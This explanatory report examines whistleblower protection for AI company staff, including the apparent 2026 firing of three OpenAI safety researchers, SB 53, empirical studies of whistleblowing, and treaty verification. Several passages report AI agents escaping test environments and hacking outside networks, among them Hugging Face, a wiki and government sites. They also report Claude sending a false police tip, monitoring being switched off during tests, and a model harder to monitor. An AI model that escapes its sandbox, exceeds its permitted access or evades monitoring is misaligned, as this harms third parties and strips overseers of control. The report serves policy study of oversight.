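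The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October the company said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

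OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator, which implies that some of the alleged misconduct did involve that work. OpenAI did not identify the information or the people who received it.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their answer in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. They also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such techniques.

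Their individual accounts differ a good deal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him which messages were at fault. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denies it.
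- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni does not deny sharing material outside OpenAI. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with directors and senior executives. The dispute is therefore about whether he had permission and whether the remaining content was still confidential.

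OpenAI suspected the three of passing on designs for its models, which they deny, according to a later report in Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood. OpenAI may already have been nervous about leaks, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

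The disappearing messages prove little, because people who care about security use them routinely. Redwood had also taken part in the Hugging Face investigation with OpenAI's permission, so a chat with someone at Redwood could have been part of the researchers' job or well outside it. But the deleted messages make it harder for the researchers to show that they shared nothing confidential.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. Koch and his two co-authors support whistleblowers for a living, and they overstate the contradiction. A company can invite evaluators in and still decide which documents they see, but it owes its staff a clear explanation of those limits. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules during the Hugging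 Face investigation.

Aschenbrenner's dismissal raised the same problem two years earlier. He too said he had shared a document with outside researchers in a way that was normal at the time, and OpenAI treated it as a leak. Perhaps each of these employees misjudged the rules, or perhaps OpenAI tolerates informal sharing until it loses trust in someone. The public evidence doesn't show which, because OpenAI has the records and has good reasons not to publish them, including that they might reveal the information it wants to protect.

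### Does SB 53 protect contact with METR?

SB 53 does not protect contact with METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock wrote before the researchers had given their accounts and reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

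Korbak's case is difficult for that view. By his account, OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR, so the contact was part of his job. If a manager can later decide that an assigned conversation went too far, staff who work with evaluators will be tempted to tell them as little as possible. Clear written permission would solve much of this problem without a new legal right to disclose.

The three researchers might have a claim on other grounds. If one of them warned a manager about a catastrophic danger, and the warning contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 would still protect that warning despite the contact with METR. Balesni's talks with directors about monitoring might qualify if he told them about a specific danger, though a general discussion of policy probably would not. In their letter, the researchers do not identify an internal warning that led to their dismissal.

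Months before the Hugging Face hack, at least two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report that Constantin describes. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin does not name the employees or report that OpenAI punished them.

### What has happened since the dismissals

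None of the three is known to have sued. On 29 October, Casar and nineteen other House Democrats sent Altman eleven sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They wanted answers by 13 November, but as members of the minority party they could not compel him to reply.

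Two official inquiries into OpenAI began at about the time of the dismissals, though neither concerned the dismissals. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. The Federal Trade Commission started investigating safety practices at both OpenAI and Anthropic. These inquiries could still matter to staff, because anyone who suspects a violation of law could report it to an official body that is already investigating.

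OpenAI said it was still committed to working with outside evaluators. An unnamed research leader wrote in a memo to staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. One recommendation was that OpenAI should set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Agreeing in general terms does not help an employee decide whether to send METR a chart.

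Korbak and colleagues also wrote that the dismissals had frightened their former coworkers into silence. They are in a position to hear from those coworkers, but they have an obvious interest in the claim, and nobody has published a survey to test it. OpenAI staff had been willing to speak out before the dismissals. In July, 394 of them signed an open letter asking for ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI. A similar letter today would give some idea of whether they are still willing.

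### Why four cases say little about the rest

These cases became public because something went wrong. An employee who warned a manager about a flawed test and then saw it fixed would have had no reason to call a reporter, and a confidentiality agreement would probably have forbidden it. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's complaint may describe a problem that xAI corrected quietly. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a new coding model to avoid tests required by European law, and that Musk had to intervene. If this is true, the public learned of it only because xAI later dismissed Kim and he sued.

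Failures can also stay hidden, because some people may have been too frightened to speak and others may have lost their jobs and accepted settlements that require silence. Nobody can therefore use the known cases to estimate how often AI companies punish warnings, or tell whether those cases make the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

The six employees took their concerns to directors, senior colleagues, outside experts and, in Coxon's case, the public. None is known to have gone to the Attorney General or a federal agency while still employed. Safety researchers may prefer to talk to people who already understand the technology, but American law does not protect disclosures to outside experts.

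Only Kim is known to have sued his former employer. A judgment in his favour would show that section 1102.5 can protect some warnings about AI, but it would not test SB 53's protection for reports of dangers that break no law.

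## Does protecting whistleblowers bring problems to light?

Whistleblower law for AI is too new to have produced much evidence, so the best evidence comes from corporate fraud and workplace safety. In those fields, protection seems to help when employers face heavy penalties for retaliation, and cash rewards bring in more reports, which are not mostly bad ones. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. In 2026, outsiders exposed at least two of OpenAI's incidents before the company did, and no employee is known to have reported any of them to the authorities.

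### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the problem. The company's own managers or directors did so in 64 cases. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the SEC 7%.

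The true figure for employees may be higher, because a journalist who broke a story might have had a secret tip from an employee. Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the company's whistleblower. Their sample excludes undiscovered frauds, so it cannot show how often employees stay silent.

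Access to inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. That advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, perhaps because outsiders work harder to expose huge scandals. Insiders may still be needed to reveal the gravest AI dangers, because outsiders who could dig through a listed company's accounts have no way to test a model that an AI company has kept secret.

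### Does legal protection make a difference?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection against retaliation. Among frauds exposed by employees or outsiders, the share exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection had encouraged people to come forward.

This is a weak test. The same reforms put pressure on auditors, whose share rose from 6% to 24%. That rise lowered the combined share of all other groups, so employees' share could have fallen even if just as many of them spoke up as before. The data also end about two years after the law passed.

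*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) studies the doctrine against dismissals that violate public policy, which AI staff in California might also fall back on. Courts in different states adopted the doctrine at different times, with 15 states having it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. The paper therefore compares changes in injury rates between states that had just adopted it and states that had not.

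Adopting the doctrine cut workplace injuries and illnesses by 11 to 13%. The effect appeared within a year and lasted for several. Employers also complied better with safety rules, which suggests that they were fixing hazards and not just hiding injuries. The researchers estimate that the doctrine explains about 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994.

Not all of this is due to whistleblowing, because the doctrine also protects workers who claim compensation for an injury. Still, it is good evidence that employers behave differently when they can't freely fire people who cause them trouble.

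Statutory protections had a smaller and less consistent effect. They reduced injuries more in states with large penalties for violations. Under the court-made doctrine, employers could owe punitive damages, which can be far larger than California's usual penalty of at most $10,000. If the pattern holds for AI companies, SB 53 will do little unless courts also award substantial damages.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income workers lose if they are dismissed but don't change whistleblower law. After the increases, workers sent more safety complaints to the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. Fear of losing income had apparently kept some workers from reporting real hazards.

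Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an AI engineer earning several hundred thousand dollars a year. The closest equivalent for that engineer is probably a firm guarantee that the company cannot cancel vested equity or block its sale.

Employees who do come forward often suffer for it. In the fraud study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said that they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed, though there were only 17 of them. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, examined lawsuits by roughly 1,600 employees who accused their employers of defrauding the government. More than a third said the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. These figures come from claims the employees made while suing.

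The long-term damage looks less severe. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with similar people at the same firms and estimated that the whistleblowers' annual income was 7 to 9% lower up to ten years later. Of the 89 whistleblowers whose careers they could trace, 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one. AI researchers are in demand and may do at least as well, unless the few companies that build frontier models all decide not to hire them.

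### How often do retaliation complaints succeed?

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send complaints first to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation cases under many federal laws. OSHA completed 3,649 cases in the 2023 fiscal year, up from 2,924 in 2018. Nearly three-quarters concerned workplace safety, and only 66 came under the airline law whose procedure the AI bill would use.

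Few complainants win outright. Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws* (2015) gives the outcomes of 3,271 cases from 2014. OSHA found that 2% had merit and dismissed 51%, while employees withdrew another 22%. About 23% ended in some kind of settlement, so roughly a quarter of the employees got something, though the figures do not show how much.

The complaints that failed weren't necessarily invented, since a careless investigation can easily miss a valid one. The Labor Department's Inspector General audited cases from the year to October 2009 and also found a 2% success rate, but about 80% of the investigations had failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*. These figures are old, and OSHA may have improved since.

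The AI bill would let employees go to federal court if the department was slow, but someone deciding whether to report a danger would still have little reason to expect a quick official finding in their favour.

### What do cash rewards add?

The False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Such fraud is especially common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for heavy regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's firms. In the three cases that had already settled, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

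Healthcare could still differ from other industries in some way the researchers did not measure. Dey and colleagues avoided this problem by using three appeals-court decisions that made rewards more generous in only some parts of the country. Their data covered more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9% more whistleblower lawsuits, and employees were no less likely to have raised the matter inside the company first. This finding should somewhat reassure employers who worry that rewards would lead staff to bypass internal channels.

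Rewards would be harder to design for AI. A False Claims Act reward comes out of money the government recovers, but a warning that prevents an accident brings in no money to share. A legislature could pay whistleblowers a share of the fines for breaking AI safety rules, but employees who report dangers that break no rule would still get nothing.

Rewards for AI employees would also have to be larger. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000, which is roughly three years' pay for an ordinary employee but about three months' pay for an Anthropic engineer on the median package.

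### Anonymity and internal hotlines

Many whistleblowers want to stay anonymous. Dyck and colleagues say in one place that 37% of the employees in their fraud cases concealed their identity, and in another that 45% did. The lower figure is consistent with their sample, in which 17 of the 27 people were named and 10 were not. These figures do not show how many people would have stayed silent without anonymity, and none of the studies described here isolates its effect.

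The largest body of evidence on anonymous channels comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's reporting tool. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits.

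In an earlier version of the research, described on CLS Blue Sky Blog in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch found that a sizeable increase in use of the system (one standard deviation) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

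The obvious explanation is that managers hear about problems early and fix them. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less, which would fit the same research's finding that companies with weak governance used their reporting systems less. An AI company therefore should not assume that installing a hotline will produce these benefits. The findings do suggest that a board should not panic when reports increase, and should perhaps worry if it receives none.

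Only 0.7% of the reports concerned accounting, although Sarbanes-Oxley had required the hotlines so that employees could report accounting problems. More than half were about matters such as discrimination and harassment. An AI company's hotline will probably also receive mostly ordinary workplace complaints, and someone will have to pick out the rare warning about a model.

Staff also need to know that a channel exists. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) examined OSHA's press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. After a release, tips from nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, and by more when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme. OSHA used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise, so the study could compare similar cases on either side. Such publicity is cheap, and California's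 Attorney General could try it with AI staff.

AIWI's interviews and survey of insiders suggest that AI companies have the same problem. But people who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may be more worried than their colleagues, so it would take a broader survey to show how common the problem is.

### Do companies behave better afterwards?

A whistleblower's report may deter misconduct beyond the problem it exposes. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* tested this with government records of whistleblower cases. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*, the sample was 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. For at least two years after the year of the allegation, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less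 aggressively than similar companies.

Wilde's result concerns the effect of an allegation, not of the law that protects the person who makes it. A company may also have improved its conduct because it was already in trouble. Regulators could check these companies' accounts every year, but nobody routinely inspects an AI company's test records in the same way.

### How many reports are false alarms?

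Business groups that opposed SB 53 feared that staff would abuse its protections. Research on fraud gives some reason to doubt this. Although healthcare whistleblowers can become rich, Dyck and colleagues found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare than in other industries. Dey and colleagues found that when courts made rewards more generous, the Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case. The shares of cases it joined and of cases that settled both rose by about 3%. If many of the new claims had been worthless, investigations would probably have become shorter and both shares would probably have fallen.

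These studies show that stronger incentives did not make reports worse on average, but they don't show what share of all reports are unfounded. OSHA's dismissal figures don't show that share either, because they concern whether an employer retaliated. A worker can be right about a dangerous machine and still fail to prove that they were fired for reporting it.

False alarms are harder to define for AI than for fraud. An investigator can establish from invoices and emails whether a company cheated the government. A warning that a model might escape control is a forecast, and competent researchers may disagree about it even after the outcome is known. Suppose twenty employees each report a different danger, and each correctly puts the chance of disaster at 5%. On average, nineteen of the twenty disasters will not happen. Anyone who judged the reports by their outcomes would call nearly all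 of them false alarms, even though every one deserved attention.

Officials would need technical staff to judge a forecast by the evidence available when the employee made it. A confidential report that proves mistaken wastes some of their time, but it does much more harm to a company if it delays a launch. If too many warnings are weak, officials could also start ignoring good ones.

Many useful AI whistleblower reports would concern matters of record, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, switched on its monitoring or told the truth about a result. The evidence from fraud and workplace safety probably applies fairly well to these reports, but it is little help in judging whether officials could tell good predictions of catastrophe from bad ones.

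### How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 offer a rough test of how much outsiders learn about AI companies without whistleblowers. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' networks (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). More incidents followed, and Koch and two co-authors list several of them in their article criticising OpenAI.

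| Incident | How it became public |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | The victim announced the breach, and OpenAI then disclosed its part (Koch) |
| Anthropic's agents enter the networks of three companies | Anthropic acknowledged in July that its agents had hacked other companies; the number comes from press reports (Stanciuc) |
| OpenAI's agents attack a German-language wiki | Outside investigators found it after OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks (Koch) |
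| OpenAI's agents and an Australian Medicare site | The New York Times reported it in September; Koch does not say who found it |
| OpenAI's agents and US government websites | The New York Times reported it in September; Koch does not say who found it |
| Claude's unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies | Anthropic reported them on 9 October |

Companies sometimes disclose their own failures, but not always promptly. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Sam Altman said of OpenAI's disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

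No whistleblower at OpenAI could have reported the Hugging Face attack at first, because no one at the company knew about it. Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had heard about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, citing a Reuters story in which unnamed sources put the delay at a week. Those sources could equally have been OpenAI staff, people at Hugging Face or investigators.

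The record is also lopsided because every incident in the table affected someone else's computers, so people outside the company had a chance to notice. A suppressed test result or a model that deceives its developer gives outsiders nothing to notice. The table therefore shows that victims and investigators catch some failures that reach the outside world, but not how many failures stay inside the company.

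### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from his office, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations.

In its complaint against OpenAI, California argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

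The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the Attorney General's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Johnson's article doesn't include a response from OpenAI.

If the allegation is true, even a state with legal power to demand documents could not find out how many incidents had occurred. An employee could help a lot, since investigators may never ask for a record they don't know exists. OpenAI may have a fair answer, such as that the demands were too broad or that the missing details would help hackers. An insider's account would still give the court something to compare with the company's.

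### What could insiders have added?

The strongest evidence is that at least two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the hack. Reuters separately reported that monitoring had been off during some earlier OpenAI tests. These employees had noticed a weakness that could let an escape go unseen, whereas Hugging Face discovered the consequences of an escape.

Their concern was also easy to check, because an official who received it would have needed only to ask whether the monitoring was running, not to predict how a model might behave. The evidence from other industries is most encouraging for this kind of report.

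It is much less certain that a report to the state would have prevented the attack. SB 53 might not have protected the employees, and unless OpenAI had broken a law, the Attorney General had no clear power to make it turn on its monitoring. In the workplace safety studies, by contrast, a complaint went to a regulator that could inspect the site and fine the employer.

An employee may still have contacted the state and helped prompt the investigation or the lawsuit. The public would not necessarily know, because the Attorney General has not yet had to publish any figures on such reports.

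## Why do people who disagree about AI risk support the same protections?

Some supporters of whistleblower protection think AI may soon cause human extinction, while others expect it to change society about as gradually as electricity did. Both groups support protection because its drawbacks are small and it would be useful whichever group is right. They agree most about protecting confidential reports to officials. They agree less about public disclosure and which dangers should count, and they disagree about what a government should do with a report.

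### The argument from concealment

People who expect companies to hide dangers reason roughly as follows:

1. A company that reveals a danger may have to delay a product while its competitors carry on, so competition rewards keeping quiet.
2. Most official information about a model's dangers comes from the company that sells it.
3. Employees can see what the company leaves out, and the company does not fully control what they do about it.
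4. The law should therefore protect employees who report dangers to someone independent of the company.

Koch and two co-authors made this case in October 2026 in response to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed in late September. The accord committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", and the companies would police themselves. Koch and the co-authors wrote that under such a regime, a frontier company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

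The argument for whistleblower protections only requires AI companies to hide serious dangers some of the time. Companies do sometimes publish information that makes them look bad. OpenAI's own white paper disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, and critics then complained that OpenAI had released the model two days after its chief scientist spoke of preventing a race towards such models.

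The third premise also needs qualifying. A company decides whom to hire, what information employees can see and whether they keep their jobs. A ban on retaliation weakens its control over whether they keep their jobs, but the company can still decide what information they see.

### The argument from routine oversight

The other argument accuses nobody of hiding anything:

1. Nobody knows how dangerous AI will be, and expert estimates differ enormously.
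2. Governments that regulate without good information may do harm, so they need facts before they impose strict rules.
3. Employees have some of those facts, and other risky industries already protect staff who report them.
4. AI employees should therefore have similar protection.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the first two premises in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

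They therefore prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turned out to be wrong. They count whistleblower protections among the measures that would help whatever happens with AI, along with early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents.

For the third premise, Bullock and Arnold point to railway workers, whom the law protects when they report "hazardous safety or security conditions". They use the music-sharing service Napster to explain why such protection shouldn't depend on whether someone broke a rule. When Napster started in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were legal. By the time courts had ruled on them, new services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle the legal position of those services until 2005. A dangerous AI practice could also spread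 for years before anyone knew whether it was lawful.

Bullock and Arnold add that insiders remain useful even when a regulator has many other sources of information. The SEC supervises a heavily regulated industry, yet it has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since its reward programme began in 2012.

Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants AI companies to be overseen as airlines and banks are. In *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026), he called for mandatory incident reports, preserved records and guaranteed access for independent auditors. He wrote that the Hugging Face hack was "not a reason to panic about AI". He did not discuss whistleblowers there, but his organisation was one of the 22 groups that endorsed the federal whistleblower bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley.

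Carson also argued that the public's knowledge of serious incidents should not depend on a company's choice to disclose them. This is close to the argument from concealment, and many people probably agree with both to some degree.

The argument from routine oversight assumes that companies sometimes leave out important information. If they always reported everything important, mandatory reports and audits would be enough. But omissions can be innocent, as when a manager misunderstands a test result or cuts it from a summary to save space. Someone who trusts companies to be honest can therefore still want employees to be able to correct the record.

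### What the two camps have proposed together

Daniel Kokotajlo had risked most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise OpenAI. In October 2024, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball published four proposals together. They still disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed two weeks earlier. A Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the proposals, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, presented their work as collaboration across political lines.

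In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), Kokotajlo and Ball proposed that companies tell the public when a model in development first shows a major new capability, though not how they achieved it. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their reasons for thinking the models will not cause a catastrophe. The last proposal was to protect whistleblowers. They suggested starting from SB 1047's protections for staff who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks, which they thought had "ended up reasonably close to the ideal".

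Kokotajlo and Ball's reasons for favoring transparency would appeal to both camps. A badly informed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it needed to. A company might also build an extremely powerful system almost entirely in secret, known only to a few companies and perhaps some senior officials. Kokotajlo and Ball also expected transparency to have fewer downsides than other rules and to win wider support.

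Some evidence suggests they were right about the support. Bullock and Arnold report that Ball and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had both reacted favourably to SB 53 by June 2025, and describe the two as libertarian-minded and focused on innovation. The bill did not yet contain its transparency rules, so their reaction is better evidence of support for whistleblower protection than for the law that eventually passed.

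Kokotajlo's second joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025. He wrote it with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, and with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. Some of the six had met at a workshop that July to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find so few.

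The six wrote in the essay that "whistleblower protections should be strengthened." They also supported regular independent audits, legal safe harbours for outside researchers and mandatory disclosure of safety measures. They agreed that very rapid AI progress would be dangerous if it happened in secret, because outsiders could not oversee it or coordinate a response.

They still disagreed about nearly everything further ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* team thought superintelligence would more likely than not arrive within a decade. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor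 have explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Each side supports whistleblower protection for its own reasons, not as a middle ground.

These statements are limited evidence of agreement. One sentence about stronger protection doesn't specify who should be protected, which reports should be covered, or who should receive them. Kokotajlo helped write both documents, so they are not independent evidence about people who share his fears. Narayanan and Kapoor's support is more independent because they had recommended whistleblower protections seven months before the joint essay.

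### Whistleblowers as a check on treaties

Some of the people most worried about AI want governments to stop its development, and they would need whistleblowers to catch violations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. Governments would track AI chips and inspect data centres. A secret project inside a military base might escape these checks, but someone working there might fear superintelligence enough to report it.

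The draft protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation or another serious risk of human extinction. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as relatives at risk because of the report. It also cancels any contract that would prevent such a report.

Under a treaty, a government may be the one retaliating against whistleblowers, and it can imprison them as well as dismiss them. The draft treaty would therefore require countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues note that neither the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its inspection system protects informants from their own governments. A 1992 American law provides some precedent for taking them in. It offered up to 750 visas to scientists from former Soviet and Baltic states.

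A credible report could lead to an inspection, and the accused country would have 24 hours to open the site. But the treaty's governing council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus. The United States and China would both be members, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own site. A refusal would alert the other country but would not show what was happening at the site.

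Support for this use of whistleblowers extends beyond people who want a halt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studied how rival states could check each other's compliance with many possible rules, such as a requirement to test models before releasing them widely. Whistleblower programmes are one of its six methods. Three others depend on security features in chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and engineers still have to develop much of this technology. A whistleblower programme needs little new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated such programmes highly feasible within a year.

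Someone under constant surveillance would find it hard to make a report. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office secured by the other side's inspectors. If all visits lasted the same amount of time, the company could not tell who had reported something. Employees could privately compare what the company had declared with what they knew, and could describe a violation but not hand over models, data or code. Baker and colleagues are still unsure how well such programmes would work, because a government could restrict a violation to a small, loyal group.

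### What is protection worth to each side?

A simple calculation shows how two people with very different fears can both favour protection. Suppose n people know about a hidden danger, and each independently reports it with probability q. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1−q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1−(1−q)^n. Suppose also that legal protection raises q from 1% to 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

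The last two columns of the table show the gain multiplied by the chance that there is a hidden danger to report. A pessimist puts that chance at 50%, and a sceptic at 5%.

| People who know (n) | Chance of a report when q is 1% | Chance of a report when q is 5% | Gain | Gain for the pessimist | Gain for the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 46 points | 23 points | 2.3 points |
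| 5 | 5% | 23% | 18 points | 9 points | 0.9 points |

Protection is worth having if this gain, multiplied by the value of exposing a hidden danger, exceeds the harm the law causes, including mistaken reports, leaked secrets and lawsuits. If twenty people know about the danger, the pessimist should support protection when the value of exposing it is at least 4.4 times that harm, and the sceptic when it is about 44 times. Both conditions are easily met if the danger is a catastrophe and the harm is a few weak lawsuits.

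The gain could be larger than the table shows, because a company that expects someone to report a danger has less reason to hide it. Scher and colleagues count on this deterrent effect in their treaty. The gain could also be smaller, because a report helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes modelled how conspiracies leak over time and estimated that one involving a few thousand people would fail within decades. He used the same formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). If the 2016 estimate is any guide, a team of twenty could hide an AI danger until long after disclosure would have helped. But Grimes was modelling people who were trying to keep a secret, and many AI employees would probably be more willing to reveal one.

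### Why the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that each employee decides independently, but colleagues have the same managers and similar contracts, and they have all seen what happened to the last person who spoke up. Suppose that in half of companies everyone is too frightened to report, while in the other half each person reports with probability 10%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that anyone on a team of twenty reports falls from 64% to 44%. If all twenty always made the same choice, the chance would be 5%.

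Employees may also stay silent because each assumes that somebody else will report. But one person's report may encourage others to confirm it. A clear law could make a whole team more willing to speak, though a single well-publicised dismissal could undo much of that.

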